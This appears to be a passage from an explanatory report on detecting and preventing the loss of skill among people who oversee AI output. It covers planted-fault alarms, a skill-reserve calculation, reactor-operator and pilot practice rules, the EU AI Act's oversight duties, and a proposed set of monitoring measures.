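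Each month, the employer takes the number of planted faults she missed, subtracts five and adds the result to her total, which can't go below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches six. While she catches 80%, she misses four faults a month on average, so her total tends to return to zero. At 65%, she misses seven, and her total grows by about two a month. If she catches 16 faults in January and 13 in each of the next three months, her total goes from 0 to 2, 4 and then 6, and the alarm sounds in April.

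The table compares this chart with two monthly rules. The waits assume that her catch rate drops suddenly and that her running total is zero at the time:

| Rule | Needless alarms per reviewer | Needless alarms among 50 reviewers | Average wait after a drop to 65% | Average wait after a drop to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer caught in a month | One in 31 months | 1.6 a month | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
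| 11 or fewer caught in a month | One in 100 months | 0.5 a month | 4.2 months | 8.8 months |
| Running total reaches six | One in 132 months | 0.4 a month | 3.5 months | 6.0 months |

The running total detects both drops sooner than the 11-or-fewer rule and produces fewer needless alarms. Compared with the 12-or-fewer rule, it takes a month longer to detect the larger drop but cuts needless alarms by about three-quarters. An employer who can't wait the extra month can lower the running total's threshold and accept more needless alarms.

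Researchers have already used this method on people who work with AI. *Reply to Henry and East*, from the Japanese colonoscopy researchers, reports a cumulative-sum analysis in which the endoscopists with high detection rates kept their improved performance when they later worked without the software. Like the rest of the study, the analysis had no comparison group.

Skill will probably fade gradually, which is harder to detect in time. For the engineer whose catch rate falls by 1.5 points a month from January, the 12-or-fewer rule has only about a 64% chance of raising an alarm by the end of July, so her employer would get the warning too late in about one case in three. The running total would probably do worse, since it is slower for both drops in the table.

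Combining a whole department's results gives much earlier warning if all its reviewers are declining. Fifty reviewers with 20 planted faults each produce 1,000 results a month. If they normally catch 800, an alarm set at 770 or fewer would sound falsely only about once in 100 months. If all 50 declined by 1.5 percentage points a month, the alarm would have about a 95% chance of sounding by the end of March, seven months before their catch rate reached 65%. It would almost always miss a decline in just one reviewer, so an employer needs both individual and department alarms. Each reviewer should also get different faults, because one unusually hard fault given to all 50 could lower the whole department's score.

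### Holding skill in reserve

Retraining that begins when a checker fails does nothing for the decisions people have to make before it takes effect. Gan and Gan therefore calculate how much skill an organisation must already have when the failure starts. If a share q of skill survives each period and new training first helps after L periods:

starting level = required level ÷ q^(L − 1)

In their example, people lose 10% of their capability per period, training takes four periods to help, and the required level is 1. Nobody has lost anything at the first decision, so people go through three losses by the fourth and must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372 to still be at 1. People who started at exactly 1 would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the three decisions after the first.

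Every input here is an assumption. Gan and Gan chose the 10% loss and the four-period delay for illustration, and a period could be a week or a year. They also assume that no trainees are already due to finish, that people don't regain skill by checking work manually during the failure, and that the failure lasts long enough to matter. The starting level is sensitive to the rate of loss. It would be 1.17 if people lost 5% per period and 1.95 if they lost 20%.

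This calculation defines capability as a reviewer's squared sensitivity index minus the squared index of people with no training in the task, not as a catch rate. With the figures from Gan and Gan's earlier illustration, reviewers who reject 5% of correct work would have to catch about 60% of errors at the start to still catch 50% at the fourth decision. To still catch 90%, they would have to start at about 96%.

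Organisations can also get through the gap with less skilled reviewers by delaying decisions, suspending the service, using a second checker or letting reviewers reject more work. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker caught 21.5% of errors when the checker first failed. With the same skill, its reviewers would catch 50.6% if they could reject 20% of correct work instead of 5%. Rejecting that much correct work may be tolerable for a week but probably not for a year.

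### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

US regulators already require reactor operators and airline pilots to stay in practice. The federal regulations for reactor operators (eCFR) combine a minimum amount of work with regular tests. To keep an active licence at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

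A shift count is a weak measure of practice because an operator could spend all seven shifts watching a plant that runs normally, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge. The requalification rules address this by requiring operators to practise particular events, which they can do on a simulator. Operators must practise startups, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year, and a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction every two years, where these events apply to their plant.

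Reactor operators must also pass a written examination in each requalification programme, which can last up to two years, and an operating test every year. The written examination covers subjects such as reactor theory and emergency procedures, so it tests mostly declarative knowledge. The operating test covers mostly procedural knowledge, because operators have to interpret instruments and handle the controls in normal and emergency conditions. The plant must keep each operator's examination papers and operating-test results until the licence is renewed, so it can compare them over time to spot a decline. Operators who do badly can go into accelerated retraining.

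The rule for airline pilots, also in the eCFR, mostly counts practice. To fly passengers for an airline, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. The rule doesn't specify how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand. It requires a check of skill only after a lapse, when the pilot must make three supervised takeoffs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure, and a check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient. Pilots must also meet separate training and checking requirements.

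| Rule | Practice it counts | Skill it tests | After a lapse or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators, 10 CFR 55.53 | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | None | 40 supervised hours |
| Reactor operators, 10 CFR 55.59 | Set exercises every one or two years | Written examination and annual operating test | The regulator may require more training |
| Airline pilots, 14 CFR 121.439 | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | None unless the pilot lapses | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, with a judgement of proficiency |

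These limits may change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it was revising the licensing rules for operators. The existing limits also don't show how much practice an AI overseer needs, because nothing links three landings or seven shifts to the number of errors a code reviewer would miss.

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for people who check AI: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that reviewers need to catch rather than on hours. This is sensible because two people may need very different amounts of practice to reach the same standard, but nobody has tested it.

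### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes employers responsible for overseers' competence but doesn't tell them how to measure it. Gan and Gan summarise the two main articles. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

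These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers organisations that use the systems as well as those that develop them.

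Some overseers will remain outside the rules even after those dates. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A hospital could therefore keep using scan-reading software released in early 2028 for years without the Act's oversight duties applying.

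Since February 2025, organisations have had a related duty concerning their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their understanding of AI. They initially had to ensure a sufficient level, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A radiologist could complete an excellent course on how AI makes mistakes and still be losing her ability to recognise a bleed.

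Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could cope if part of the system failed. The law therefore leaves the most important quantities unmeasured, including catch rates, unaided performance and how quickly either declines. An employer could appoint a skilled reviewer in 2027 and have no record in 2030 of whether she was still skilled.

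The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful oversight in its TechDispatch *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) as active involvement that improves the system's decisions. The guidance's list of flawed assumptions about oversight includes the belief that operators know what to do and are able to do it. It calls for adequate training and enough time to review each decision, and its practical approaches include auditing and sampling. It doesn't interpret the law, so an organisation that ignores it isn't necessarily breaking any rule.

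This definition is demanding if an organisation takes it literally. An agency can't tell from a log that a benefits official opened and approved 60 claims whether she improved any of them. To find out, it would need experts to judge a random sample of the AI's decisions and hers. That sample would show whether she improves decisions now, but not whether she is getting worse at it.

### A small set of measures

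An employer could combine five measures. The figures assume a department of 50 reviewers who need 15 minutes for a proper review, and the frequencies are starting points that nobody has tested for AI overseers:

| Measure | Purpose | Frequency | Cost | How people could game it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of practice without AI | To warn before skill falls | Weekly entries | A few minutes a week, plus the practice | Logging easy tasks, or using a chatbot on a phone | Recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill; untested for AI overseers |
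| Planted faults, with verified changes mixed in | To show a falling catch rate | 20 faults a month each | About 5 hours a month each for the faults, plus preparation | Learning what planted faults look like, or rejecting more | Airport screeners' scores track covert tests; alarms for AI overseers are an untested proposal |
| Unaided test of noticing, diagnosing and taking over | To tell lost skill from haste or trust in the AI | Every six months, and after an alarm | Half a day each time | Memorising old questions | Reactor operators take similar tests; the six-month interval is an untested proposal |
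| Exercise with the AI switched off | To see whether the team can cope until help arrives | Yearly | A day of slower work | Holding it when the best people are on duty | Untested proposal |
| Expert audit of 300 accepted outputs | To find errors nobody thought to plant | Quarterly | About 75 hours a quarter for the department | Choosing easy outputs, or letting the same AI do the audit | Can estimate the errors that reviewers miss; untested as a warning of deskilling |

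Override rates are not on the list because they can fall for too many reasons, but a sudden change in them still justifies bringing the audit forward.

The planted faults take the most time, about 60 hours per reviewer a year. A department that can't spare those hours could give each reviewer five faults a month instead of 20. It would still know its overall catch rate to within about five points each month, but it would take much longer to notice that one reviewer's performance had declined.

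An employer's response to an alarm can matter more than its choice of alarm. Suppose the engineer who reviews 400 changes a month suddenly drops from catching 80% of faults to 65%, so she misses six more a month. The running total takes 3.5 months on average to raise an alarm, arranging an unaided test takes another two weeks, and retraining takes three months. Over those seven months, she would miss about 42 extra faults. If a second person rechecked her work from the day of the alarm and caught the extra faults, only about 21 would get through. Using the faster monthly alarm without a second reviewer would prevent only six of those 42.

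The second reviewer can start work before the unaided test shows whether the engineer needs training or better working conditions. A drop in practice hours warrants a milder response, because she may not have lost any skill yet. Her manager could assign her two faults a month to trace without AI.

People will have less reason to cheat if a low score leads to help rather than a smaller bonus. Employers can also make cheating harder by auditing randomly chosen outputs and replacing planted faults often. The eCFR rules for reactor operators forbid anything that compromises the fairness or consistency of a test, even unintentionally. An employer could adopt the same standard, which would cover a manager who innocently told her team the week of the exercise.

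Gan and Gan propose a study that could show whether such warnings come early enough. Teams would receive an AI checker at different times, in random order, and researchers would log their practice and repeatedly test them without the checker. If practice fell in the first few months and unaided scores fell a year later, employers would know roughly how much warning the log gives. If scores held up despite the lost practice, employers could stop keeping the log.
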